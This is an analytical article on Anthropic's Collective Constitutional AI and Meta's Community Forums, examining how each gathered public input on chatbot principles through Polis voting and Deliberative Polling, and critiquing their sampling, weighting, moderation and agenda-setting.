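# Public input into AI model principles: Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's Community Forums

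## The two programmes and the ideas behind them

The company that trains a chatbot's underlying model normally writes the rules about what the chatbot may say, what advice it may give and when it should refuse. Public input into AI model principles means asking people outside the company what those rules should be. Two developers tried this on a large scale in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation founded that year, to ask about 1,000 US adults to propose and vote on rules, and then trained a model on the outcome. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab to bring people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States together online for a weekend of discussion about chatbots, with a survey before and after. Meta ran a similar event in five more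 countries a year later.

Both programmes started from the question of who, besides the developer, should decide how a chatbot behaves. A company could put that question to the public because written rules can be built into a model.

### Constitutional AI

Developers commonly shape a model's behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two responses from a model and pick the better one. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict their picks, and developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that the preference model scores highly. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) objected that this typically takes tens of thousands of human judgements, and that nobody can read that many and say what values they add up to. Their alternative, developed at Anthropic, replaces the human judgements about harm with a model's judgements,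 and steers the model with a short written list of principles, which they called a constitution.

The process starts with a model trained only to be helpful. The researchers give it a prompt meant to draw out a harmful response. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model names an app that can do it. They then ask the model to criticise its response against a principle and rewrite it. The rewritten response calls the idea an invasion of privacy and advises against it. They can repeat this cycle several times, drawing a principle at random each time. They then train the model on the final rewritten responses.

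The retrained model then produces two responses to the same prompt, and a model answers a multiple-choice question about which better fits a given principle, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." These choices, collected over a large set of prompts, replace the human comparisons. The researchers mix them with human judgements about helpfulness, train a preference model on the mixture, and use its scores to train the chatbot. A principle therefore affects the chatbot indirectly, through many comparisons, and only where the two responses differ in a way relevant to the principle.

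The list suits public input because it is short and in ordinary language. Bai and colleagues used around ten principles. Someone with no knowledge of machine learning can read such a list, object to it, or write another.

### Why the companies asked in 2023

Bai and colleagues said in a footnote that they had chosen their early list of principles in a fairly ad hoc way and that a larger set of stakeholders should rework it. By May 2023 Claude had a longer list of 58 principles, which the later experiment used as its Standard constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (2023) traced this list to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service, rules from the rival laboratory DeepMind, an attempt to include non-Western perspectives, and Anthropic's own trial and error. Anthropic defended the Declaration as among the most representative sources of human values it could find, since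 drafters from different legal and cultural backgrounds wrote it and every UN member state had ratified at least part of it. The company admitted that its own staff had decided which texts to borrow from and how to word the result. It also acknowledged critics who thought AI models carried a particular political ideology, and said it was exploring ways to produce a constitution "more democratically".

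The experiment followed in October. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic explained that a written constitution makes a model's values easier to see and so exposes the "outsized role" of the developers who select them. In a policy memo with the same title (December 2023), Anthropic wrote that across the industry, a small number of developers set models' values and the public has little opportunity to weigh in.

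Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded Anthropic's partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, early in 2023 to find ways for large groups to steer new technology. Andresen (2023) reports in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* that they thought existing democratic institutions move too slowly for AI and that profit is a poor stand-in for human values. They had begun a series of pilots called Alignment Assemblies, including one with OpenAI in June 2023 in which members of the US public ranked the risks of AI. OpenAI was also funding other experiments in democratic input, so Anthropic and Meta were joining a wider movement among developers. According to *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's technique appealed to the organisation because written principles steer a model directly, which gave the public a concrete way to influence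 it.

Meta gave a broader reason for seeking public input. In *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI*, published in June, Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that most people could not know what to think amid so much hyperbolic optimism and pessimism. He argued that developers should be open about their work and involve people in setting the limits within which AI systems operate. He presented the new forum as part of the same effort as the Oversight Board, an outside body that Meta set up in 2020 to review its decisions about content. He promised less than Anthropic attempted, saying that the principles participants favoured "could then help inform" Meta's systems, alongside advice from experts.

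These reasons all come from the organisations' own announcements, so they are evidence of how the companies wanted to present the work at least as much as of why they did it. They do explain why the two programmes took different forms. Anthropic wanted the public to help write a particular document, while Meta wanted considered opinion to inform product and policy decisions it had not yet made.

### Polis

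Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected participants' answers on Polis, an open-source web platform whose development began in 2012. Its best-known use was a public consultation in Taiwan on how to regulate Uber. The organiser describes a topic and enters a few seed statements so that the earliest participants have something to vote on. Participants see one short statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They may also submit their own statements for others to vote on. Gelauff (2026) points out in *It Takes Three to Converse*, a study of 119 Polis conversations, that participants cannot reply to one another's statements.

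*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), the developers' own account, describes how the software processes votes. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and records agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. If a participant never saw a statement, the software fills the gap with that statement's average. Principal components analysis, a standard statistical technique, then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike lie close together, and a clustering algorithm divides the map into opinion groups. Besides counting votes overall, Polis computes a group-aware consensus score, which is high only when every opinion group tends to agree with a statement. A large group therefore cannot give a statement a high score if a small group objects, provided the software has recognised the small one as a group.

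The algorithm tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that separates people most cleanly. Because it never reports a single group, Anthropic's finding of two groups is weak evidence by itself that the public was divided. Gelauff adds that the organiser also shapes the result by choosing the seed statements, the rules for accepting new ones and whom to invite. The software also selects which statements each person sees next, favouring those that are new, attract agreement or help to place the voter on the map.

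### Deliberative Polling

Meta's forums used Deliberative Polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin, now at Stanford, devised in 1988. It starts from the complaint that most people improvise their answers to ordinary polls because they have little reason to study most public questions. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, borrow the term "nonattitudes" for these answers.

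The remedy is to survey a random sample, let its members learn about and debate the issue, and then ask them the same questions again. In the classic form, participants receive briefing materials that lay out the main arguments on each side and spend a weekend together. They talk in small, randomly assigned groups under trained moderators and put their questions to a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Many of these polls also survey a control group that does not deliberate, so that organisers can distinguish the effect of the weekend from that of events in the news. Meta moved the format online and replaced the human moderators with an automated one.

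The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, in *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, counts more than 150 uses in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. It also makes the strong claim that the changes in opinion represent the conclusions the public would reach if people had the chance to become better informed. That holds only if the materials are balanced and the participants resemble the people who do not turn up. Some evidence supports the claim. Fishkin and Luskin report that in a 1999 poll on whether Australia should become a republic, the share of participants who knew how a prime minister could remove the proposed president rose from 16% to 73%. They also report that across their polls, the people who ended up best informed accounted for a disproportionate part of the change in opinion. They answer the worry that discussion pushes groups towards extremes by reporting that about half the small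 groups polarised and about half did not. I would put more weight on these findings if they came from someone else, because Fishkin has directed or advised every one of the events.

 

### Adding up preferences or forming them

The two methods draw on two theories of what it means to consult the public. Social choice theory takes people's preferences as given and studies fair ways to combine them. Training on human feedback belongs to this tradition because it combines many separate comparisons into a single score. Deliberative theory holds that the preferences worth counting are those people reach after hearing reasons. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024), the conference paper on Anthropic's experiment, places Polis between the two theories because participants supply ideas as well as votes.

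Anthropic described its exercise as online deliberation, but it did not meet Fishkin and Luskin's definition, which requires participants to weigh competing considerations through discussion and answer arguments with contrary arguments. On Polis, a voter who rejects a statement cannot explain why, and nobody can try to change her mind. She may benefit from seeing a view she had never considered, but the votes largely record the opinions people brought with them. Polis does let participants write the statements, however. Participants in a deliberative poll know more by the time they answer, but the organisers write the questions.

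The two theories meet at one technical point. Suppose three people rank three policies for a chatbot that receives medical questions:

| Person | Ranks first | Ranks second | Ranks last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | refuse | general information | full advice |
| Ben | general information | full advice | refuse |
| Cem | full advice | refuse | general information |

Two of the three prefer refusing to general information, two prefer general information to full advice, and two prefer full advice to refusing, so majority voting produces a cycle. The cycle arises because Cem prefers both extremes to the middle. It could not arise if everyone placed the policies on the same line and liked each one less the further it was from their favourite. Theorists call such preferences single-peaked. Fishkin and Luskin report that deliberation makes preferences more nearly single-peaked, at least on issues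 that are not already prominent. People may still disagree after deliberating, but they agree more on what the disagreement is about, which makes a majority vote more meaningful.

Both companies asked participants to judge statements one at a time rather than rank them in this way. This avoids circular rankings, but the public can approve two principles that conflict, and the method doesn't settle which should prevail. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

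### The programmes in order

Before its October 2023 Community Forum on chatbots, Meta had held two others, a pilot on climate misinformation in 2022 and a much larger forum that December on bullying and harassment in the metaverse, its virtual-reality worlds. Sources number the forums differently. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, which Broxmeyer wrote as Meta's governance director, treats the climate event as a pilot and the metaverse event as the first full forum, which makes the chatbot forum the second. Democracy Technologies, a publication whose reporter observed the chatbot forum, calls it the third. Identifying the forums by date and subject avoids this confusion. The figures for Meta's events below come from Meta's own list, except those for the metaverse forum, which are Broxmeyer's.

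| Date | Organiser and subject | People | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Meta, climate misinformation | 257 | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, United States |
| December 2022 | Meta, bullying and harassment in the metaverse | over 6,000 | 32 countries |
| Published 17 October 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, rules for a chatbot | 1,002 | United States |
| 28–29 October 2023 | Meta, principles for AI chatbots | 1,545 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States |
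| October 2024 | Meta, AI agents | 887 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey |
| November 2025 | Meta, AI agents (an "industry-wide" forum) | 503 | India, United States |
| November 2025 | Meta, wearable devices | 550 | India, United States |

Participants in Anthropic's programme submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers used these to write the Public constitution, which has 75 principles. They then trained two small models in the same way, except that one used the Public constitution and the other used the Standard constitution. They published the Public constitution, the data and a comparison of the models.

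The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI* announced the October 2023 event with the question of what principles should guide how generative AI engages with users. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the British government, was also a partner. Democracy Technologies put attendance at over 800, well below Meta's figure of 1,545, and described two online sessions of about three hours each, one on how chatbots should give guidance and advice and one on how they should interact with people. In April 2024, the partners released a report on participants' opinions before and after the event. Meta had not committed in advance to any particular response.

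## Choosing whom to ask

Anthropic and Meta each hired a survey company to find a cross-section of ordinary adults. Both samples were probably more interested in AI than the populations they were meant to represent, because Anthropic's included only people who had recently read or talked about generative AI, and Meta's included only people who had agreed to spend part of a weekend discussing it with strangers online.

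### Anthropic's screened sample

Anthropic considered other ways of finding participants, including social media advertisements, op-eds and approaching people its staff already knew. Another option was snowball sampling, in which participants recruit further participants, starting from groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning. This would have reached people with a direct stake in how AI treats minorities, but it would have been unclear what larger population they represented. The team chose US adults as a "reasonable and manageable first step". According to the conference paper, it did so partly because several team members lived in the United States and knew it well.

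PureSpectrum, a survey company with experience in academic research, supplied the 1,002 participants. Anthropic aimed to match the adult population on age, gender, income and geography. It did not match on race because it relied on the demographic categories that PureSpectrum tracked. The sample may have contained about the right share of Black or Hispanic adults, but the recruitment method did not ensure this. The omission matters because some of the rules under discussion concerned racism and discrimination. The paper calls the sample "representative". Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) calls it "roughly representative", which fits the method better.

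To take part, people first had to answer two multiple-choice questions about the topics they had discussed with friends or family in the past month and the news they had read in the past four months. "Generative AI/Chat GPT" was listed among answers such as the economy, TikTok and food, so respondents could not easily guess which answer would let them in. Anthropic added the screen because pilots without it drew spam and confused submissions, including a rambling sentence about whether somebody was going on vacation.

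Anthropic's accounts differ on who qualified for an invitation. The paper's main text describes asking people whether they had read about generative AI *or* discussed it. According to the appendix and the original announcement, invitations went to people who chose the AI answer to *both* questions. The appendix is probably right, because it reproduces the questions and the qualifying answers. The difference could be large. If 30 out of 100 adults had discussed generative AI, 40 had read about it and 20 had done both, requiring either one would admit 50 people and requiring both would admit 20.

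Anthropic assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023, but that figure gives little support to the assumption. The screen required people to have both discussed generative AI with family or friends and read an article about it, so it could have excluded many of the 58% along with everyone else. Anthropic's description of the screen doesn't include how many people failed it. Matching the sample on age or income doesn't fix the problem, because a 70-year-old who talks about ChatGPT then represents all the 70-year-olds who don't.

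People who are more familiar with AI hold different opinions on some questions. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), the Stanford report on Meta's 2023 forum, found that among American participants, chatbot users were about 20 percentage points more in favour of humanlike chatbots than non-users before the discussions began. They were also 20 to 30 points more in favour of letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships. A much larger survey of 51,993 Americans, which Anthropic (2026) commissioned in late 2025, found that 54% of people who use AI at work every day worry about job losses, compared with 70% of people who do not use it at all. However, the heaviest users were about as likely to favour government regulation of AI (74%) as the public (71%).

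Both surveys compare users with non-users, a sharper contrast than Anthropic's 2023 screen drew. They suggest the screen could have mattered a good deal for rules about companionship or risk, and much less for rules that nearly everyone supports. The later survey also set quotas for race and education, which shows that a company can balance an online sample on those traits if its supplier records them.

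Anthropic could have checked whether older or poorer participants, for example, voted differently from the rest. It chose not to, citing privacy and a wish to avoid claiming that its data "spoke for" particular groups, though it conceded that such an analysis might help ensure that marginalised people were adequately represented. Polis's opinion groups can't replace this analysis because they don't account for voters' demographics.

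### Meta's recruitment funnel in 2023

Meta's sample came from YouGov, a polling company whose online panels consist of people who have signed up to answer surveys. YouGov interviewed about 4,000 panel members in each of the four countries. It asked them whether they would like to join a series of online discussions and whether Stanford could have their email addresses. It then divided those who said yes into a larger group, whom the organisers invited to the forum, and a control group, who would only answer the survey twice. Chang and colleagues give these figures:

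| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Expressed interest | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to the forum | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Turnout among the invited | 31.7% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| Assigned to the control group | 472 | 291 | 350 | 389 | 1,502 |
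| Controls who finished | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |

About 9.4% of the people YouGov interviewed took part. That slightly understates how willing people were, because the organisers held back 1,502 interested people as controls. If they had invited everyone who was interested and seen the same turnout, about 13% would have taken part. Most of the loss came from the two-thirds of interviewees who did not express interest. Brazilians were the most likely to sign up but the least likely to attend.

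The organisers had planned for 200 participants per country and got nearly twice as many. The plan would have made 800 in total, which may be the source of Democracy Technologies' attendance figure of "over 800". The report's text and table also differ slightly. The number of interviews in Spain is 3,897 in the text and 3,987 in the table, and only the table's figure fits the total. For Germany, the text has 399 people completing the second survey, while the table has 402 participants.

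### Weighting and the claim to represent whole countries

Chang and colleagues call the participants "highly representative" of the four populations and conclude that the results generalise to each of them. They base this on weighting, which counts some people's answers more heavily than others' so that the sample matches the population on chosen traits.

YouGov weighted its sample by raking, which adjusts the weights until the sample has the right mix of age and gender, then adjusts them again for education. The second adjustment disturbs the first, so the procedure repeats both until the sample matches all the targets. In the United States, YouGov took its targets from the Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey and included race, which Anthropic's sample had left out.

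The Brazilian sample relied heavily on weighting. Only 26 of the Brazilian participants (7.74%) had a primary education or less. In a later table, apparently after weighting, their share is 21.7%, so each of them counted, on average, nearly three times. This corrects the sample if people who join a survey panel and spend part of a weekend discussing chatbots resemble other Brazilians with little schooling, but it magnifies the difference if they don't.

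Education was a poor basis for comparison in Germany as well, because YouGov had no data on study after secondary school. The report compares only the shares with some secondary education, which were 98.0% of the control group and 98.1% of participants. For Spain, the table gives the share of participants with higher education as 5880.0%, but the other rows imply about 49%.

A better test uses something the weights did not cover, such as experience with AI. Before the event, 59.5% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, and the figures for the other three countries were slightly higher. The Pew Research Center survey that Anthropic cited for its 58% figure ran in March 2023, and Pew's headline was that few Americans had tried ChatGPT. Use grew quickly in the seven months between the two surveys, and Meta's question also covered other chatbots, but these differences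 are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Meta did not screen for familiarity with AI, but people who had used chatbots seem to have been more likely to volunteer.

This weakens the claim more in some countries than in others. In Brazil and Germany, Chang and colleagues found that chatbot users and non-users mostly agreed, so too many users in the sample would have changed the results only slightly. The United States had some of the widest gaps, so its averages on romance and humanlike design probably overstate how permissive the public was.

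YouGov's panel also departs from the random sampling that gives Deliberative Polling its authority. A random sample gives every member of the population a chance of selection, but people who never join an online panel have none, however carefully the pollster weights those who do. To lower practical barriers, Meta says it helps participants with devices, internet access and childcare where they need it. This helps people who want to attend and can't, but most of the people YouGov interviewed did not want to attend.

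### Participants against the control group

Chang and colleagues also check what they call attitudinal representativeness. They compared how participants and controls rated 36 proposals before the forum, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). If the two groups began with similar opinions, the people who attended were probably typical of those who had been interested.

At the usual 5% significance threshold, 36 comparisons should produce about two differences by chance. The United States had one, Spain two and Brazil three, which is about what chance would produce. Germany had 13. The largest was on a proposal to let informed users do whatever they like with chatbots, including having romantic relationships. The control group rated it 4.83 and participants 3.77. German participants were also less favourable than controls towards chatbots that use people's online activity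 to personalise responses (4.04 against 4.98) and towards humanlike chatbots that do not tell users what they are (2.76 against 3.53). They were more supportive of relying on globally recognised authorities such as the World Health Organization. Perhaps Germans who worried about chatbots were more willing to spend time taking part.

Chang and colleagues reply, correctly, that the German differences are small on a scale of 0 to 10 and that the two groups always fell on the same side of the midpoint. But the gap of 1.1 on romantic relationships is as large as the biggest change of opinion that the report credits to deliberation in Germany, so it is inconsistent to dismiss the gap as negligible while presenting the change as a finding.

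Passing the test also proves less than it appears to, because the groups were small enough for the comparison to miss real differences. American participants gave 0.57 points less support than controls to letting people use chatbots in their relationships with others who know about it, a difference that was not statistically significant. More importantly, everyone in the control group had also joined YouGov's panel and agreed to a weekend of discussion. Comparing them with participants can show whether turning up was associated with particular opinions, but not whether volunteering was. YouGov had also interviewed 10,868 people who did not express interest. If the baseline survey asked them about the same proposals, their answers would have made a much stronger test, but the chapter on representativeness does not use them.

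The control group was still useful as a baseline for later changes of opinion, and for that purpose it helps that its members were also volunteers.

### Which countries

Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, and Chang and colleagues describe them as places with many Meta users. For the October 2024 forum, it chose India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, Meta wanted to extend public input beyond the Global North.

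The second design resembled the first. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes five independently recruited samples and a control group of 1,033. There were 887 participants, or about 177 per country, less than half the 2023 average. They deliberated in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, which excluded, for example, Nigerians who speak only Hausa or Yoruba and Indians who speak only Tamil or Bengali.

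The lab is housed at Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL). CDDRL's research brief *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* first describes the participants as representative of the general population in all five countries. Its later account of the method claims only that the sample was "representative with respect to gender" and that participants and controls were balanced on demographic traits and attitudes to AI. The narrower claim is easier to accept because large majorities of the participants had already used AI, including nearly 70% in Turkey, and it would be surprising if that held for the general population of all five countries in 2024.

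Meta could have chosen a different public. For its 2022 forum on the metaverse, the organisers weighted the results to represent the world's social media users, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab*. An online panel can represent people who are already online much more credibly than it can represent a whole country. But a forum of users leaves out people who are affected by chatbots and never use them.

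The choice of countries matters because their opinions differ widely. Before deliberating in 2023, Brazilian participants gave an average rating of 7.01 to letting chatbots use people's online activity for personalisation. Americans gave it 5.18 and Germans 4.04. Averaging the four countries equally gives 5.49, which indicates mild support. Without Brazil the average falls to 4.99, and without Germany it rises to 5.98. Chang and colleagues avoid the problem of an average that depends on which countries are included by telling readers to treat the forum as four separate deliberations. Meta cannot avoid it so easily if it wants one rule for a chatbot it offers everywhere.

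### A US public and "human values"

A thousand Americans would be an odd group to define the human values with which developers often say they want to align AI, and Anthropic does not claim that its sample could do so. It argues in its paper that different publics want different things from AI, so anyone running such a process must say which public they are consulting "to avoid implicitly assuming universality". It says the priorities of its sample cannot represent everyone whom language models affect, and it does not even claim that the sample expressed the will of the US public as a whole.

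Labelling a constitution as the work of a particular sample of Americans is a good answer to the charge of overclaiming. The label prompts readers to ask what Nigerians or Germans would have written, a question that is hidden when a company presents its list as universal. But naming a public doesn't justify choosing it, and Anthropic's reasons for choosing Americans were practical. The answer would also be less reassuring if a developer trained a product for worldwide use on the result. Better sampling cannot settle whether a company should be the one to choose the public at all, because that is a question about authority.

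Spreading a survey across more countries can mean having few people in each. OpenAI later recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom had to be able to read English, to review how models should behave on value-laden questions. About a third lived in the United States, leaving an average of fewer than 40 in each of the other 18 countries. OpenAI heard from many more countries than Anthropic did, but it could not say much about what people in most of them wanted.

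## Setting the agenda and collecting answers

Anthropic let its participants propose rules on Polis, while Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab prepared proposals for theirs to discuss. The sponsor's influence is easier to see in Meta's design than in Anthropic's, where the influence came through the example statements Anthropic supplied and the submissions that moderators rejected.

### Writing rules on Polis

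Anthropic invited participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" It told them that a team of AI researchers was running the exercise because it wanted its AI to behave in line with the public's values, and that the exercise would produce rules for training a chatbot. Participants could also open an FAQ or send feedback through a form, but they received little other preparation.

The opening text on Polis sets the frame, scope and tone of what people submit, according to *Prompt*, a guide from the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains the software. A request for chatbot rules draws answers about the chatbot's manners, honesty and dangers, but does not prompt people to say what data a company may train on or whether it should release the chatbot.

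Anthropic also changed Polis so that participants had to cast at least 30 votes before they could add a statement, or vote on every available statement if there were fewer than 30. Anthropic found that this reduced duplicates and nonsense, presumably because people had seen the existing statements. Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. Anthropic gives an average of 34, but that is the number of votes divided by the 1,127 statements. Since the average was not far above the 30-vote minimum, many people probably stopped soon after reaching it.

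A common rule of thumb is that about one in ten Polis participants writes a statement and the rest only vote. Anthropic's participants wrote more than one each on average, perhaps because a survey company had recruited them for the task. Polis limits each statement to 140 characters (Connor 2026, *Computing consensus*), which is enough room for a rule but rarely for its exceptions.

### What the moderators removed

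The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the submissions on its own, using criteria that it and Anthropic had set beforehand. It removed duplicates, statements about the product's features rather than its values, and statements that were hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant, technically infeasible or too badly phrased to understand. This left 275 statements, roughly a quarter of those submitted, as candidates for the constitution.

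The moderators rewrote statements instead of deleting them where they could. For example, "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users." According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* guide, a Polis organiser can do this by pasting the text of a rejected statement back in as a seed statement, but cannot restore the original. Participants do not learn whether the moderators accepted what they wrote.

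Some deletions were more open to dispute. The moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. They removed a demand that the AI keep up with current events, because a constitution cannot supply a model with news. They also rejected a statement that people with a criminal record should not have access to AI, which concerns who may use the product rather than how it responds.

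Each decision makes sense if the purpose is to produce principles for Constitutional AI, which can only favour one written response over another. But whether a chatbot should report a user who seems to be planning a crime is a serious question about privacy and safety, and the participant who raised it had understood the invitation. A statement that the AI should refuse to help with unlawful acts was kept, so participants could still influence the part of the issue that fitted the training method. The method therefore narrowed the agenda as well as implementing it.

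The moderators also applied the feasibility test unevenly. The final constitution contains a principle favouring responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement", but a model learns nothing lasting from a conversation unless its developer retrains it. Anthropic acknowledged that "reasonable people can disagree" with the moderation and released the data from before and after processing, so outsiders can check each decision.

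### The influence of the seed statements

Anthropic entered 21 seed statements before the voting began. In pilots without them, participants were often confused and proposed rules that were out of scope. The team sorted candidate seeds by features such as whether they promoted good behaviour or warned against bad, whether they concerned rights or risks to humanity, and whether they were likely to be controversial. It then aimed for a fairly even spread. Seven of the 21 came from Anthropic's own constitution.

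The team concluded that the seeds were unlikely to have made a "material difference" to the result. It argued that participants later submitted many more statements, so only the earliest voters were especially likely to see the seeds.

Polis favours newer statements, so seed statements appear less often as a conversation goes on. They can still appear, because Polis may show any accepted statement to any participant at any time, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly*. If Polis had chosen evenly from all 275 statements, a participant would have seen two or three seeds in her first 30 votes. Statements present from the start can also collect votes from everyone, while late ones may receive only a few.

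The minimum number of votes strengthened the seed statements' influence at the beginning. The first participant had to vote on all 21 of Anthropic's examples before writing anything. Later participants read those examples together with the rules earlier participants had written.

The final document offers a more direct test. Anthropic published the seeds, a list of the statements it merged and the finished constitution, which together show what became of each seed. Nine of the 21 survive among the 75 principles, some almost word for word and others merged with similar statements:

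| Seed statement, shortened | Taken from Anthropic's constitution | Similar statement merged with it |
|---|---|---|
| Be as helpful to the user as possible | No | Help the human as much as possible |
| Do not say racist or sexist things | No | Do not encourage racism |
| Do not be threatening or aggressive | Yes | None |
| Do not harm the user or anyone else | No | Never be harmful to anyone |
| Act on values of universal human equality | Yes | Treat everyone equally well |
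| Respect rights to freedom, equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination | Yes | None |
| Do not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty | Yes | None |
| Do not threaten humanity | Yes | Do not wish to eradicate humans |
| Give no information without being very confident of it | No | None |

The nine seeds make up 12% of the 75, which is hard to call immaterial. But five of them had a close counterpart among the other statements, so those ideas would probably have reached the constitution anyway. The other four are the most likely to have had a real effect. Three of those came from Anthropic's constitution, and probably few Americans would have thought to ask a chatbot not to endorse slavery. Even the effect of these four is uncertain, because the moderators removed duplicates and may have deleted a participant's version of a seed while keeping Anthropic's wording.

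Other evidence favours Anthropic. The cut-off score for entering the constitution was slightly above the median, so fewer than half of all statements passed, and the seeds passed at about the same rate (43%). Participants were also quite willing to reject the organisers' statements. Anthropic had marked eight seeds as potentially controversial, including ones on free speech, historical injustice and the needs of marginalised communities. None of those eight passed, compared with nine of the other 13.

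The seeds therefore seem to have changed a few principles but not the overall character of the list. Their effect on what people thought to write is harder to measure. Anthropic added them because they changed what participants submitted, which suggests that the effect was noticeable. Like the seeds, most of the published submissions consist of "The AI should" followed by a general virtue or prohibition. The practitioner's guide *Facilitating a Polis Conversation* compares seeds to chalk lines on a playing field, because people take them as a sign of what they are allowed to say, and recommends leaving gaps for participants to fill.

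Anthropic ran only one Polis conversation. Randomly assigning participants to two conversations with different seed statements would have shown whether the choice of seeds changed the outcome. The seeds do affect the later comparison between the Public constitution and Anthropic's own, because five of the principles the two share were seed statements.

### Meta's prepared proposals

Meta's participants could not add their own rules. The company's generative AI and governance teams set the topics together with Stanford's lab, according to Democracy Technologies. The result was 38 proposals, which Chang and colleagues group under 12 questions. The questions included which sources a chatbot should draw on, whether it should use people's past conversations and online activity, how humanlike it should be, and whether people should be able to have romantic relationships with it.

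This agenda differed from the one that emerged on Polis. None of the 12 questions was about disability, self-harm or scams, which each have a principle in the Public constitution. The Public constitution contains nothing explicit about romance, and its only principle on personal data is a general one about privacy. Meta's staff could foresee decisions that most chatbot users had not yet thought about, while Anthropic's participants raised needs that a product team might not have listed.

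The comparison also shows a drawback of letting the sponsor set the questions. Participants could say how a companion chatbot should behave, but none of the 12 questions covered whether Meta should put one in its apps. Canning Malkin, an independent researcher who studies citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that public-sector organisers face the same problem. She said governments rarely treat deliberation neutrally and limit how far it can go before anyone selects the experts and participants.

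Answers can be hard to interpret when a proposal combines several ideas. Someone who wants adults to be free to use chatbots as they please but dislikes artificial girlfriends had no good way to rate the proposal that covered both. The Computational Democracy Project tells Polis organisers to reject statements that contain more than one idea, because nobody can tell which part people were voting on. One of Anthropic's seed statements broke this rule by combining freedom, equality, fair treatment and discrimination in a single vote.

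### A weekend of moderated discussion

Before the event, participants in Meta's forum received about 50 pages on its purpose, how chatbots work and the topics for discussion. Each proposal came with background and arguments for and against. An advisory committee checked these materials and supplied many of the experts who answered questions. Its review gave participants some protection against a one-sided briefing from Meta or Stanford, although the same committee influenced both the written arguments and the choice of speakers. The organisers also showed video versions of the materials during the event, which helped people who had not done the reading.

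Participants then met by video in groups of about ten, with people from their own country and in their own language. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports 166 groups. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which the lab built with a team of computer scientists, moderated the discussions automatically. It managed a queue of speakers and cut each off after 45 seconds. It also prompted people who had stayed quiet, intervened when someone was uncivil, and moved the group from one proposal to the next.

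Towards the end of each session, the platform helped the groups agree on questions for a panel of six experts, who answered them in front of everyone. Afterwards, participants and the control group repeated the survey they had taken before the forum.

A reporter from Democracy Technologies sat in on one group's discussion of the proposal on romantic relationships. The first speaker had no objection as long as users were informed, and mentioned the film *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with a voice assistant. Another found the idea creepy but added on reflection that it might be less harmful than prostitution. Polis would have recorded only an "agree" vote from the first speaker and perhaps a "disagree" or "pass" from the other.

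Participants had at most six hours across two sessions to discuss 38 proposals, or about nine and a half minutes for each. If nine people each spoke once for 45 seconds, that would take nearly seven of those minutes, and the six hours also had to include introductions and the expert panels. If every group covered the full agenda, there was time for little more than one round of opinions on most proposals. A shorter list would have allowed longer discussions, but Meta would have received answers to fewer questions.

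The reporter found that many participants did not realise they could give up the rest of their 45 seconds, so groups under the automated moderator sat in silence where a human moderator would have stepped in. Some people kept their cameras off and said nothing despite repeated prompts. The reporter saw only a few rooms but still judged that there was enough substantive discussion for the format to have a future, mainly because it is cheap. A company can run 166 groups at once without hiring and training 166 moderators.

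### How far the set-up shaped the answers

The control group can show that attending the forum changed people's opinions, but not which part of it changed them. The participants read a briefing, watched videos, talked to strangers and listened to experts, while the controls did none of these things. A third group given only the briefing would have separated the effect of the materials from that of the discussion. A fourth group given differently written arguments would have shown how much the wording mattered.

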